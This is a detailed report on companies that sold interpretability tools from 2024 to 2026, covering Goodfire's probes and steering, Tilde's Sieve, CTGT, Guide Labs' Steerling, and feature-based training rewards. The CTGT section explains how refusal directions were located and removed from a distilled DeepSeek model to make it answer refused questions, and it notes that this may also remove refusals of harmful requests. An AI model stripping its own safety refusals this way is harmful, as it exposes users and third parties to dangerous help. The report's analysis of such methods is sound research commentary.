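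| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | F1 of 51%, against 96% for the SAE probe | Slightly higher |
| GPT-5 Mini as judge | Comparable | 10 times higher |
| Claude Opus 4.1 as judge | Comparable | 500 times higher |

The 51 and 96 percent figures come from the same Llama model, so its activations contained information about personal data that prompting did not reliably extract. But an F1 of 96 percent is compatible with recall from about 92 to 100 percent. At 92 percent, about one item of personal data in 13 would get through.

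### What the detector saves

Goodfire published cost ratios but no prices, so a calculation in dollars needs a few assumptions. Suppose a company checks a million messages a day, each 100 tokens long, and pays Ember's later list price for Llama 3.1 8B, $0.35 per million tokens. The probe then reads 100 million tokens a day, which costs $35, or $1,050 over a 30-day month. Applying Goodfire's ratios gives the cost of the judges:

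| Detector | Cost per month | Extra cost over the probe |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | $1,050 | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | $10,500 | $9,450 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $525,000 | $523,950 |

If Rakuten paid a different price per token, all these amounts would change in proportion. The low end of the range is also uncertain, because Goodfire's customer story gives savings of 15 to 500 times, while the technical post gives 10 to 500. At 15 times, the cheapest comparable judge would cost $15,750 a month. Even this modest volume would have exceeded Ember's standard limit of 50,000 tokens a minute, or 72 million a day, so a customer of this size would have needed its own arrangement with Goodfire.

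Few companies would run a model as expensive as Claude Opus 4.1 on every message, so the saving of 10 or 15 times is more realistic. That saving also has little to do with SAEs, because nearly all the cost is in running Llama. A probe on raw activations is just as cheap as using SAEs, and DeBERTa is probably cheaper than either.

### Why the features won this time

The SAE's advantage over the raw probe contradicted the detection tests by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, and it surprised Goodfire too. The company suggested four possible reasons:

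- The difference between synthetic and real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier tests.
- Its SAE had only eight times as many features as the activation has numbers, while earlier studies mostly used 32 times as many. A smaller dictionary may split concepts less and so generalise better from little data.
- The detector classified single tokens, while the earlier tests classified whole prompts.
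- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

In follow-up experiments on data like the training data, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the two languages mixed, but not in English alone. The Japanese comparison is weaker evidence because it used a different version of Llama and a larger dictionary. In another experiment, the team mislabeled between 1 and 50 percent of the personal data in the training set. SAE probes were generally more robust to these errors, even in English.

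Deng offered a simpler explanation in the Latent Space interview, saying that Rakuten's data was noisy. When Goodfire had good data for other detection tasks, probes on raw activations often did better than probes on SAE features. This fits the idea Smith and colleagues had tested, that a probe limited to a few features is less able to learn accidental patterns. But their harmful-intent detector showed no such advantage, so a customer can only find out which probe is better by training both, which takes little extra work once the SAE exists.

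DeBERTa did at least as well, but Goodfire says Rakuten didn't use it because probes are more flexible. To detect a new kind of data, the owner of a fine-tuned model must either train it further, perhaps making it worse at its old task, or run a second model. A company that already has a sidecar can add another probe for almost nothing. This is a good argument for a business with dozens of rules to enforce, but a weak one for a business that will only ever need to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails. Goodfire also said that the features behind the detector's decisions were very interpretable, which would help in checking whether it relies on accidental patterns, but it did not publish that analysis with the other results.

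Rakuten separately says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it develops and applies guardrails to remove personal data from the inputs and outputs of generative AI models. It does not name a supplier or method, so its statement supports the existence of the filter but not Goodfire's accuracy figures.

### Features in a genome model

Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, does for DNA roughly what a language model does for text. Its tokens are the four chemical letters of DNA, and it learned to predict the next letter by training on 9 trillion letters from all domains of life. People can't read its output the way they read a chatbot's, so it is hard to tell what it has learned.

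Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes an SAE trained on layer 26 of the model's 32-layer version, using equal amounts of DNA from prokaryotes and eukaryotes. Goodfire had used much earlier layers for Llama. The company guessed that a model choosing between four letters needs few layers to predict the next one, so it can keep working out biological patterns until near the end.

Some of Evo 2's features were active on DNA that codes for proteins, and others on DNA that codes for the RNA molecules that help build proteins or on DNA left behind by viruses. Other features corresponded to the shapes that parts of a protein fold into, such as the spiral called an alpha helix. The model was trained only on DNA, so it must have learned these patterns from the sequence.

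Goodfire and the Arc Institute checked the labels by comparing where each feature was active with existing genome maps, on which biologists have marked genes and other elements. This is a better test than most language model features get, because the maps exist independently of Evo 2. For one region of the *E. coli* genome, the features also matched a protein structure from AlphaFold 3, but this comparison is less independent because AlphaFold 3 is another AI model.

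The work appeared in *Nature* in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026), which several Goodfire employees co-wrote. The paper shows that the SAE recovered known biology. A feature that matches no known biology might be a discovery or meaningless, and only an experiment could establish which.

Steering was less advanced. Goodfire reported "early signs of life" in using features to design new protein structures and called the task considerably more complex than steering a language model. Prompting easily beat feature steering with language models in AxBench, but users can't ask Evo 2 in English for a protein with more helices, so the potential demand for steering is greater in biological models.

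### A possible sign of Alzheimer's in blood

Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and on methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. With an additional classifier, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The company did not know which signals the model used, and it had to choose among thousands of candidates for expensive laboratory work.

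Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) reports that ordinary probes found accurate information about both the methylation and the length of each fragment in the model's last layer. The probes did not show which of the two the diagnosis depended on, so the team trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients, much as Goodfire's steering preview had, to measure each feature's influence on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

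This was unexpected, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation. Researchers already used fragment lengths to detect cancer early, but nobody had applied them systematically to Alzheimer's.

Next, the team tested the idea without the model. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeatedly resampled the training patients and kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90 percent of the samples. They then used a logistic regression on those 11 to try to separate patients from healthy people in an independent group of 25.

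| Measurements used | AUROC in the independent group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Fragment length scored higher, but its interval overlaps heavily with methylation's, so 25 people are too few to establish that fragment length is the better signal. The training group was also small, with 81 people from a single Oxford University study.

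The classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's specifically, not brain disease in general. The classifier could also have learned something peculiar to the Alzheimer's samples, such as how a clinic handled the blood. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect such a difference instead of the disease.

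The independent group provides a small but real test of this finding outside Pleiades. At the time of publication, Prima Mente was also running laboratory experiments, and validation in larger groups was under way. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89 percent success in clinical cohorts, but that figure concerns the whole model and doesn't test the explanation based on fragment length. Data from 25 people is limited support for Goodfire's claim that this is the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

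The project used an SAE in the way that Peng and colleagues recommend, to find a hypothesis that ordinary measurements could then test.

### Predictions for 4.2 million variants

When a child has symptoms of a rare genetic disease, doctors compare the child's DNA with ClinVar, a public database of about 4.2 million genetic variants and their known effects. ClinVar lists about 2 million of these variants only as having uncertain significance.

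Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic, an American health system, used Evo 2 to predict what these variants do. *EVEE*, a preprint by Pearce and colleagues (2026), describes a probe that estimates whether a variant causes disease by comparing Evo 2's activations for the normal sequence with those for the sequence containing the variant. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants that change a single letter. The probe scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although it had not been trained on either.

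To explain a prediction, the team trained more probes to recognise known biological elements, such as splice sites, where a cell cuts and joins RNA. For example, if a probe scores a splice site at 0.9 in the normal sequence but 0.2 with the variant, the drop suggests that the variant damages the site. A language model turns all such changes for a variant, along with facts about the gene, into a short explanation in English.

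None of this work used an SAE, and Goodfire concedes that the explanations are therefore limited to mechanisms biologists already know. It suggests that SAEs could supplement the probes by finding unnamed features.

The strongest check on the predictions from outside Evo 2 came from laboratory data. In deep mutational scanning, biologists make many versions of a gene and measure how well each one works. Pearce and colleagues report that the probe's performance carried over to such data for four genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2, in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. The ClinVar scores are less informative about the hardest cases because they measure agreement with experts on variants that experts have been able to classify. The other 2 million may be uncertain because they are harder.

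The explanations have had a weaker test, because an LLM judged them. It gave explanations of 154 well-understood variants an average of 3.8 out of 5, against 2.8 for explanations written without the probes' results. Goodfire says that experts need to review the explanations and that the predictions need to be tested in experiments. Other researchers can check the results using the public *EVEE* dataset, which contains 4,252,870 variants, each with about 4,900 probe outputs besides the main prediction.

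### Diagnosing a robot and searching for materials

The robotics project is the least documented. Goodfire's *Robotics & Vision* reports that information was lost about midway through the unnamed team's model and that the model did not use many of the earlier camera frames it received. Goodfire traced unstable behaviour to "brittle internal features" and proposed corrections that did not require full retraining. *Robotics & Vision* gives no figures and doesn't say whether the corrections worked.

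The same page describes a similar inspection of EchoJEPA, a model trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. Goodfire found that electrocardiogram signals had leaked into the training pipeline, which could make a model appear to interpret the ultrasound images when it was relying on the electrocardiogram. Catching this kind of fault before deployment is useful, but the page again gives no figures.

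Radical AI, which uses robotic laboratories to develop materials, received a search method for its work on new semiconductors. It was using MatterGen, a model that refines random noise step by step into a crystal structure. Radical AI wanted materials with a band gap (an electrical property) of 4 to 6 electronvolts. Only 15 percent of MatterGen's candidates were in that range, and only 6.5 percent were also stable, new and different from one another.

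Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* (2026) describes a probe that reads MatterGen's activations as it generates a material and predicts the band gap of the finished material. The software accepts any step that improves the predicted band gap. It sometimes accepts a step that makes it worse, but less often the worse the step is. The method produced 27 to 30 percent more usable candidates, which would raise the 6.5 percent baseline to about 8.3 to 8.5 percent. The team judged the candidates by computer calculation and did not report making any of them.

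### Steering in live products

No customer is documented as using steering in a live product. Rakuten's detector only reads activations. Radical AI's search comes closer, but it accepts or rejects the model's steps without editing the model's activations. Haize Labs steered models in tests to find their weaknesses. The confidentiality fix and the Coca-Cola recommendation in Bissell's talk were demonstrations. Paint with Ember was open to the public, but it was Goodfire's own tool and has since closed.

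In the Latent Space interview, Goodfire's Deng said that steering in the company's first API had fallen short of prompting and fine-tuning. Bissell, also of Goodfire, then demonstrated steering on Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, by turning up a feature for Gen Z slang while the model looked for a bug in some code. The model began calling the code "massive" and "wild" but could still use its tools. This was a considerable engineering achievement, but when a host asked about production use, Deng answered that the eventual product was not yet clear.

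Deng wanted steering to be useful for more than changes of style. She said that making a model better at something like legal reasoning would take far more sophisticated interventions and new learning algorithms. By then, Goodfire was putting more of its effort into training, where it had used a model's internals to reduce hallucinations.

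## Other companies that sold control over model internals, 2024 to 2026

At least one company outside Goodfire had a problem that steering seemed suited to fix. Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find ones that break it. The model followed most of Benchify's long instructions well enough, but it kept using regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text), which the tests were not supposed to contain. When Benchify reworded the instructions to prevent this, the model began to break other rules. Benchify had also tried having a second model rewrite the answers, and had given that up too.

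### Tilde's conditional edit

In December 2024, the month Goodfire opened Ember, Tilde Research published Sieve. Tilde trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, which took about nine hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It chose the kind of text that a single customer's model would write, whereas Goodfire had built its dictionary mainly from chat data to serve customers with many different needs.

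Sieve looks for signs of a regex and edits the activation only when it finds them. In outline, for a feature with value $h_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + (c - h_i)\,d_i & \text{if } h_i > \theta \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold and $c$ is the lower value at which the software holds the feature. This is the same idea as Ember's conditional edits, with one feature as both the condition and the thing to change. It takes little compute because the software uses only one row of the encoder and one column of the decoder instead of running the whole SAE.

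Tilde compared the SAE features with directions from probes trained on its own labelled examples. The SAE features were better at both detecting and preventing regexes. Marks wrote in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that this was, if true, the first known use of SAEs on a problem "found-in-the-wild". He had expected SAEs to help where good labelled data is hard to get, but was surprised that steering had fewer side effects than a prompt. The likely reason is that Benchify's prompt already had more rules than a small model could follow. Marks guessed that larger models would not have this problem. He put the chance that Tilde had merely been unlucky with its probe data at about 30 percent.

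A simpler method, which Tilde had not tried, is to throw away any answer that contains a regex and generate another. A program can spot a regex without reading activations. If the model breaks a rule in 10 percent of its answers, this takes an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts per usable answer. The Sieve team agreed that it would probably work well here. With 20 independent rules, each broken 10 percent of the time, the average rises to 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2 attempts. An edit that cut each failure rate to 1 percent would reduce the average to about 1.2. Steering would therefore be more useful for a long list of rules, or for rules that a program can't check, than for the one rule in the case study.

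Benchify did not put Sieve into production, because it was giving priority to other parts of its software.

### CTGT's edits to refusals

CTGT, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024 by Cyril Gorlla and Trevor Tuttle, sold edits that did not need an SAE. The founders began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own R1 model. The distilled model refused many questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. According to VentureBeat's *New method lets DeepSeek and other models answer sensitive questions*, CTGT ran prompts likely to trigger a refusal and looked for the directions in the model's activations associated with refusing. The team worked out what each direction controlled, then added a step to the inference code to weaken those directions.

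The formula comes from Cyril Gorlla (2025), in *Launch HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News that introduced CTGT's API, Mentat:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the direction, with length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $\alpha = 1$ gives $(0, 4)$, which removes the component of $h$ along $v$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the result is $(1.5, 4)$, which halves that component, and with $\alpha = -1$ it is $(6, 4)$, which doubles it.

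This edit grows with an activation's existing component in the censorship direction, so an activation with no such component stays the same. Adding a fixed vector would instead change every activation by the same amount. Gorlla wrote that amplifying the direction "guaranteed refusal", but by this formula that can only be true of prompts that already activate it.

CTGT tested the edit on 100 sensitive questions. The original model answered 32 percent of them, and the edited model answered 96 percent. CTGT described the remaining 4 percent as extremely explicit. These percentages are the company's own figures and count any answer, true or false. CTGT also said that the edit did not make the model less accurate. No outside group is known to have repeated the test.

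The closest thing to a check is a separate University of Virginia study, *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025). It found a direction in open-weight models that controls whether they refuse or comply, and another in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that suppresses their reasoning. These findings make CTGT's method plausible, but the study didn't test the 96 percent figure.

Such an edit might also remove refusals that have nothing to do with censorship, because Cyberey and Evans studied models tuned to refuse harmful requests. CTGT said its model would not become reckless if users removed only unnecessary censorship, but someone still has to decide what is unnecessary. One of CTGT's example prompts is a request for tips on getting around firewalls, which one customer might consider censored information and another a security risk.

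### From censorship to company policy

By the time Mentat launched in December 2025, CTGT was mainly selling accuracy and compliance. Gorlla reported that suppressing "misconception" features in GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had raised its accuracy from 21 to 70 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. Suppressing misconceptions depends on someone deciding which beliefs are false. Gorlla's example of a misconception was that chameleons change colour for camouflage, but a reader objected that camouflage is one of the reasons.

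Other readers asked what the API did. One had noticed that Mentat offered closed models such as Claude, whose activations CTGT cannot reach. Gorlla answered that closed models get only the second part of the product, a "policy engine" that works on text. Customers upload rulebooks, PDFs or Slack conversations, and the software breaks these down into elements such as forbidden words, key phrases and tone. It arranges the elements in a graph and uses the graph to decide which rules apply to a given text. When asked which features the API suppressed, Gorlla did not name them, but said that the API ran the configuration behind the benchmark results, plus some sample personas. Mentat customers thus got a package that CTGT had put together, rather than searching for features and setting their values as Ember customers could.

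In the customer story that Gorlla told in most detail, an insurance technology company was using Claude to produce industry codes, which insurers use to judge the risk of a person's occupation. Claude gave a code that existed but was not valid in the year of the claim, and the policy engine caught it. This check is useful, but it uses Claude's text rather than its internal features, so any company could build one without interpretability.

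CTGT's launch post gives 96.5 percent as GPT-OSS-120b's accuracy on HaluEval-QA, a public test for hallucinations. Y Combinator's *CTGT*, a profile by the startup's investor, gives the same number as the share of hallucinations prevented in benchmarks from "enterprise deployments". If both figures come from the same test, the profile wrongly presents a public test result as a result from customers.

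By July 2026 CTGT was also selling models it had trained by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment in which CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The new model did not inherit the censorship, even though CTGT had not edited its activations, the method the company had originally used to remove censorship. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and CTGT did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

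### Concepts built in from the start

Tilde and CTGT both searched an already trained model for useful directions. Guide Labs, a startup that trains its own models, argues that this can't be made reliable because nothing in ordinary training forces a model to keep its concepts in a form that an outside tool can find. It cites research in which random baselines matched trained SAEs on tests of interpretability, probing and editing. It also cites research in which SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different features.

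Guide Labs released its alternative, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. The company first needed a list of concepts and a large amount of text labelled with them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes a system called Atlas that collected hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. Atlas then trained a model that labelled over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

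Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in masked tokens, and it writes text in blocks, where an ordinary model writes one token at a time. Its layers are otherwise much like those of other language models. The difference comes after the last layer, where a concept module splits the activation into three parts: named concepts, further concepts that the model found for itself, and a remainder. The score for a possible output token $y$ is then a plain sum:

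$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

$k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its direction. $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the strength and direction of unnamed concept $j$. $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, which serves the same purpose as the error term in SAE steering. $W_y$ is the list of weights that turns an activation into a score for token $y$. If the concept "Marine Sea Life" has strength 0.8 and $K_i \cdot W_y$ is 5 for the token "reef", the concept adds 4 to that token's score.

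The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, so training has to turn predictions for single tokens into one for the chunk:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

This is the probability that concept $c$ appears at least once, if the tokens are treated as independent. If the predictions for three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.84, so a single high prediction is enough to make it high.

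The model could still use the strength of a named concept to carry unrelated information that helps it predict text. To discourage this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training, nearly always at the start and less often later. Another part of the training loss penalises overlap between the named and unnamed concepts.

The sum is exact, which no SAE can provide, but it covers only the last step. It doesn't show how the layers below the concept module compute the strengths, and those layers are as hard to interpret as any other model's.

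### Raising and lowering a concept

Guide Labs offers Steerling through Clarity, a chat website that opened by invitation in June 2026 (Plant and Guo, 2026). *Introducing Clarity* gives the example of a user who asks about African fauna and gets an answer about land animals. The user clicks a steering button, searches for "marine", picks "Marine Sea Life" and amplifies it, and the new answer is about fish. Clarity also shows which concepts contributed most to each chunk of a reply, along with similar passages from the training data. Madsen and colleagues state that these passages may not have caused the reply.

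To amplify a concept, the software adds its direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations at every layer from a chosen point onward. This is the same vector addition as in other kinds of steering, and most of it happens before the concept module. What Guide Labs has changed is the origin of the direction, which is one of the model's own parameters and not an estimate made afterwards. The strength is

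$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\,(e_c \cdot W_y)}$$

where $e_c$ is the scaled direction and $\tau$ is a target that is the same for all concepts. If $\tau$ is 6, a concept that can raise some token's score by 2 per unit gets a strength of 3, and one that can raise a score by 3 gets a strength of 2. This calibration is meant to make it unnecessary to tune the strength separately for each concept. Users can also combine concepts, which Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, calls "concept algebra".

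Suppression takes an extra step. Subtracting a direction lowers the scores of the tokens that point the same way, but raises those of tokens that point the opposite way. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The software therefore also adjusts the final scores with

$$\ell_v \rightarrow \ell_v - s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e_c \cdot W_v)$$

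where $s$ is the strength of the suppression. This lowers the scores of related tokens and leaves the others alone. In effect it is a weighted list of discouraged words, which the model writes for itself.

Guide Labs concedes that rewording a prompt can often achieve the same result as amplifying a concept, and sees suppression as the better reason to use its controls. In its example, a chatbot described a computer scientist as a man without being told the person's gender. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns", which a user searching for "gender" might never have tried, made the description gender-neutral. Guide Labs adds that the chatbot could now be trusted more to help with hiring, but one neutral description is no evidence of how a model would rank candidates.

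*Interpretability without actionability*, published in March 2026, reported a less favourable result. The researchers tried to correct model errors by setting Steerling's concept strengths directly, and ran other interpretability methods on an ordinary Qwen model. They concluded that such methods can't correct a model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. The study came out before Clarity, which uses a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions, and before the steering method in the August report. It still counts against the idea that building concepts into a model is enough to make it correctable.

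### What it costs in performance

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text, according to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026).

The models also differ in training compute, data and design, so the 10 percent gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone. Madsen and colleagues tested the concept module's effect more directly by training ordinary and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. The module caused a small, fixed shift in how performance scaled, and the penalty did not grow with compute. The module makes up 4 percent of Steerling's parameters and would make up under 1 percent of a frontier model's.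 Concept predictions also became more accurate as the models grew. If these results hold at much larger sizes, the main expense would be labelling a trillion tokens and training a new model from scratch. Steerling is the largest test so far, but it is a small model, with 8 billion parameters.

### What a customer could get in 2026

| | Tilde's Sieve | CTGT | Guide Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | SAE trained afterwards | Comparison of prompts, afterwards | Built in during training |
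| Models covered | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Open-weight models for edits, any model for text checks | Steerling-8B only |
| What is open | Code and SAEs | The formula, but not the list of features | Base model and technical report |
| Availability | Free to download, never a hosted product | On sale to companies | Clarity, by invitation |

CTGT is the only one of the three with a product on general sale, and feature editing is just one part of that product. Customers run the software on their own machines, which suits banks and insurers that won't send data to a small startup.

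The three also differ in what happens when a better model comes out. Tilde's method would require training a new SAE, perhaps for a few GPU-hours if the model is the same size, and finding the right features again. CTGT would have to repeat its search for directions. A Guide Labs customer would have to wait for the company to train another model.

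## The end of the feature API and the move into training, 2026

In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the SAE demo interface and the API, in a line added to the page where McGrath and colleagues had described its 2024 steering preview. It gave no reason, shutdown date or advice on what to use instead. Goodfire's blog had no post about the decision, at least up to April, though it had published three other posts that February.

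The dictionaries remained available after the hosted service ended, since Goodfire had released them for both Llama models in January 2025. Anyone able to run Llama could still steer it with their own code. Goodfire offered custom projects to companies that wanted help. It later offered self-service users a replacement, a research agent called Silico, and was taking early-access requests for it by June.

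Goodfire never confirmed why it ended the feature API, but the timing suggests that steering's shortcomings were a reason. Deng admitted in the same month that steering had fallen short of prompting. In the August interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam went further and called steering "cheating as a solution". He thinks it is excellent proof that a mechanism matters, but it leaves the model itself unchanged.

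Balsam's example came from WeirdChat, Transluce's collection of strange replies that models give reliably. When asked whether a person who has had four drinks should drive home if everyone else has had eight, models consistently say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the answer to one neuron whose output rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer and, by Balsam's account, had no off-target effects. Balsam saw this as only a diagnosis. The real goal was a model in which the neuron responded strongly enough in the first place, which requires changing the model's weights through training.

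### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath, now Goodfire's chief scientist, had set out this goal in February in the company's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The essay criticizes developers' reliance on guess-and-check, in which they train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again, without seeing what any one example teaches. McGrath proposes using interpretability to examine what a model is about to learn from each example, and then accepting or rejecting parts of it. Goodfire calls this *intentional design*.

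The essay's example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at maths, but would also make it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire used the gradient, which training computes to decide how to change the weights. For each SAE feature $i$ it calculated

$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,i}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

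where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h_{t,i}$ is the feature's value at token $t$, $d_i$ is its direction and $g_t$ is the gradient in the residual stream. A feature scores high if it is active in the text and the update would push along its direction. The list included maths and pirate speech, as expected, but also encouraging language and "transitional phrases beginning with So", which nobody had meant to teach.

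McGrath reports that deleting the pirate part of the gradient eventually fails, because training on the texts still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire's rule is therefore "not fighting backprop" (backprop is backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients).

One method that follows the rule is positive preventative steering, which McGrath lists among Goodfire's inspirations. The developer adds the pirate direction to the model's activations during training. The model then already sounds like a pirate, so training on the texts changes its style little, and it mostly learns the maths. Ember sold the same vector addition, but here the developer stops it after training, so users of the finished model never run it.

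McGrath concedes that the pirate problem is a toy example and that a developer could instead write maths solutions in plain English and train on those. He claims that intentional design has the advantage of needing no extra data and allowing a different choice for every example. A language model with a set of written principles might eventually make those choices. In February, Goodfire's methods could shape only fairly simple behaviours, and McGrath left the evidence to later papers.

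### A probe that hands out rewards

The first of these papers, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), addressed hallucinations. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. A program can score a maths answer at almost no cost, but checking a factual claim usually takes an LLM judge with web search, which is expensive. The paper used probes on Gemma 3 12B to do most of the judge's work.

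They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemma wrote answers, and Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or not. These labels trained the probes that find false claims. The full procedure has five steps:

1. A probe reads Gemma's activations at each token and marks where each claim begins and ends.
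2. Another probe reads the activations across the whole claim and estimates the probability that it is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, the software opens a separate conversation in which Gemma must maintain, retract or correct the claim, and write a suitable reply.
4. A further probe estimates the probability that the reply deals with the error. Retractions and corrections have separate probes, both trained on Gemini's verdicts.
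5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The reward is a product:

$$R = \ell \cdot s \cdot p$$

Here $p$ is the probe's estimate, $\ell$ measures whether the reply is legible, and $s$ measures whether it is on topic. Gemma itself judges the last two from the text. Because the terms multiply, gibberish that the probe scores highly still gets little reward. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the model might have learned to retract everything. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues also adjusted the rewards to keep it near 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

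The result was a 58 percent reduction in hallucinations, as counted by Gemini. Suppose the original Gemma would have made 100 false claims:

| What removed the false claims | Number removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer of them | 10 |
| Seeing a correction in its own answer made the model more careful afterwards | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolved the claims they addressed, minus any new errors | 13 |
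| Still present | 42 |

These figures come from the most compute-intensive setting, in which the model wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim. The software decided by majority vote whether to retract or correct the claim, then used the reply with the highest reward.

Only 10 points of the reduction come from the new weights alone. The other 48 require the probes to run alongside the model and interrupt it, which is the kind of run-time correction that intentional design was supposed to make unnecessary. When Prasad and colleagues used the same probes on the original Gemma, with no extra training, and inserted its corrections into its answers, the reduction was about 31 percent. Much of the benefit therefore came from good detection.

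With corrections inserted, the detector caught only 56 percent of the false claims, though 85 percent of the claims it flagged were false. The model corrected 22 percent of the false claims it caught, properly retracted 36 percent and mishandled the rest.

Side effects were small, which had not been true of Auto Steer. The trained model scored within a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks and lost two points on the tenth, MMLU. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, against 63.6 before, so it had not simply become evasive. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9 percent of the time.

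One weakness is that Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final count. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probes may learn the same mistake and the count will not show it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

### The 90-fold saving

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much, but they never ran that version. The $3,818 excludes the cost of the Gemini labels needed to build the probes, so a developer who trains once on a small scale would save much less than 90-fold.

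Gemma could also judge its own replies inexpensively by rating them from 1 to 10. To test this, Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 replies to each flagged claim. The replies chosen by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen by Gemma's ratings. Rakuten's SAE probe had similarly outperformed Llama's own judgments.

### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

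In its next project, Goodfire examined training data before any training took place. The data consisted of preference pairs, each a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones. It also teaches the model incidental traits the chosen responses share, such as emojis or extra length.

The main dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 pairs that the research institute Ai2 had published for its Olmo models. Ai2 also publishes Olmo's training recipes and the model versions saved between training stages. It explained in September 2026 that this let Goodfire change one part of the process and compare the result with the official model. Few other models would have allowed this, because most developers of open-weight models release the weights without the training data.

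In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe the method, which Goodfire markets as predictive data debugging. They ran every response through the model before its DPO training and used an SAE to record which features were active. Single features were often too narrow, so they clustered features that tended to activate together. They also grouped the response pairs by subject, ignoring which response was chosen.

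For each pair, a cluster of features gets a score $u$. Each feature counts +1 if it appears only in the chosen response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the average. The forecast for one group of pairs is

$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$$

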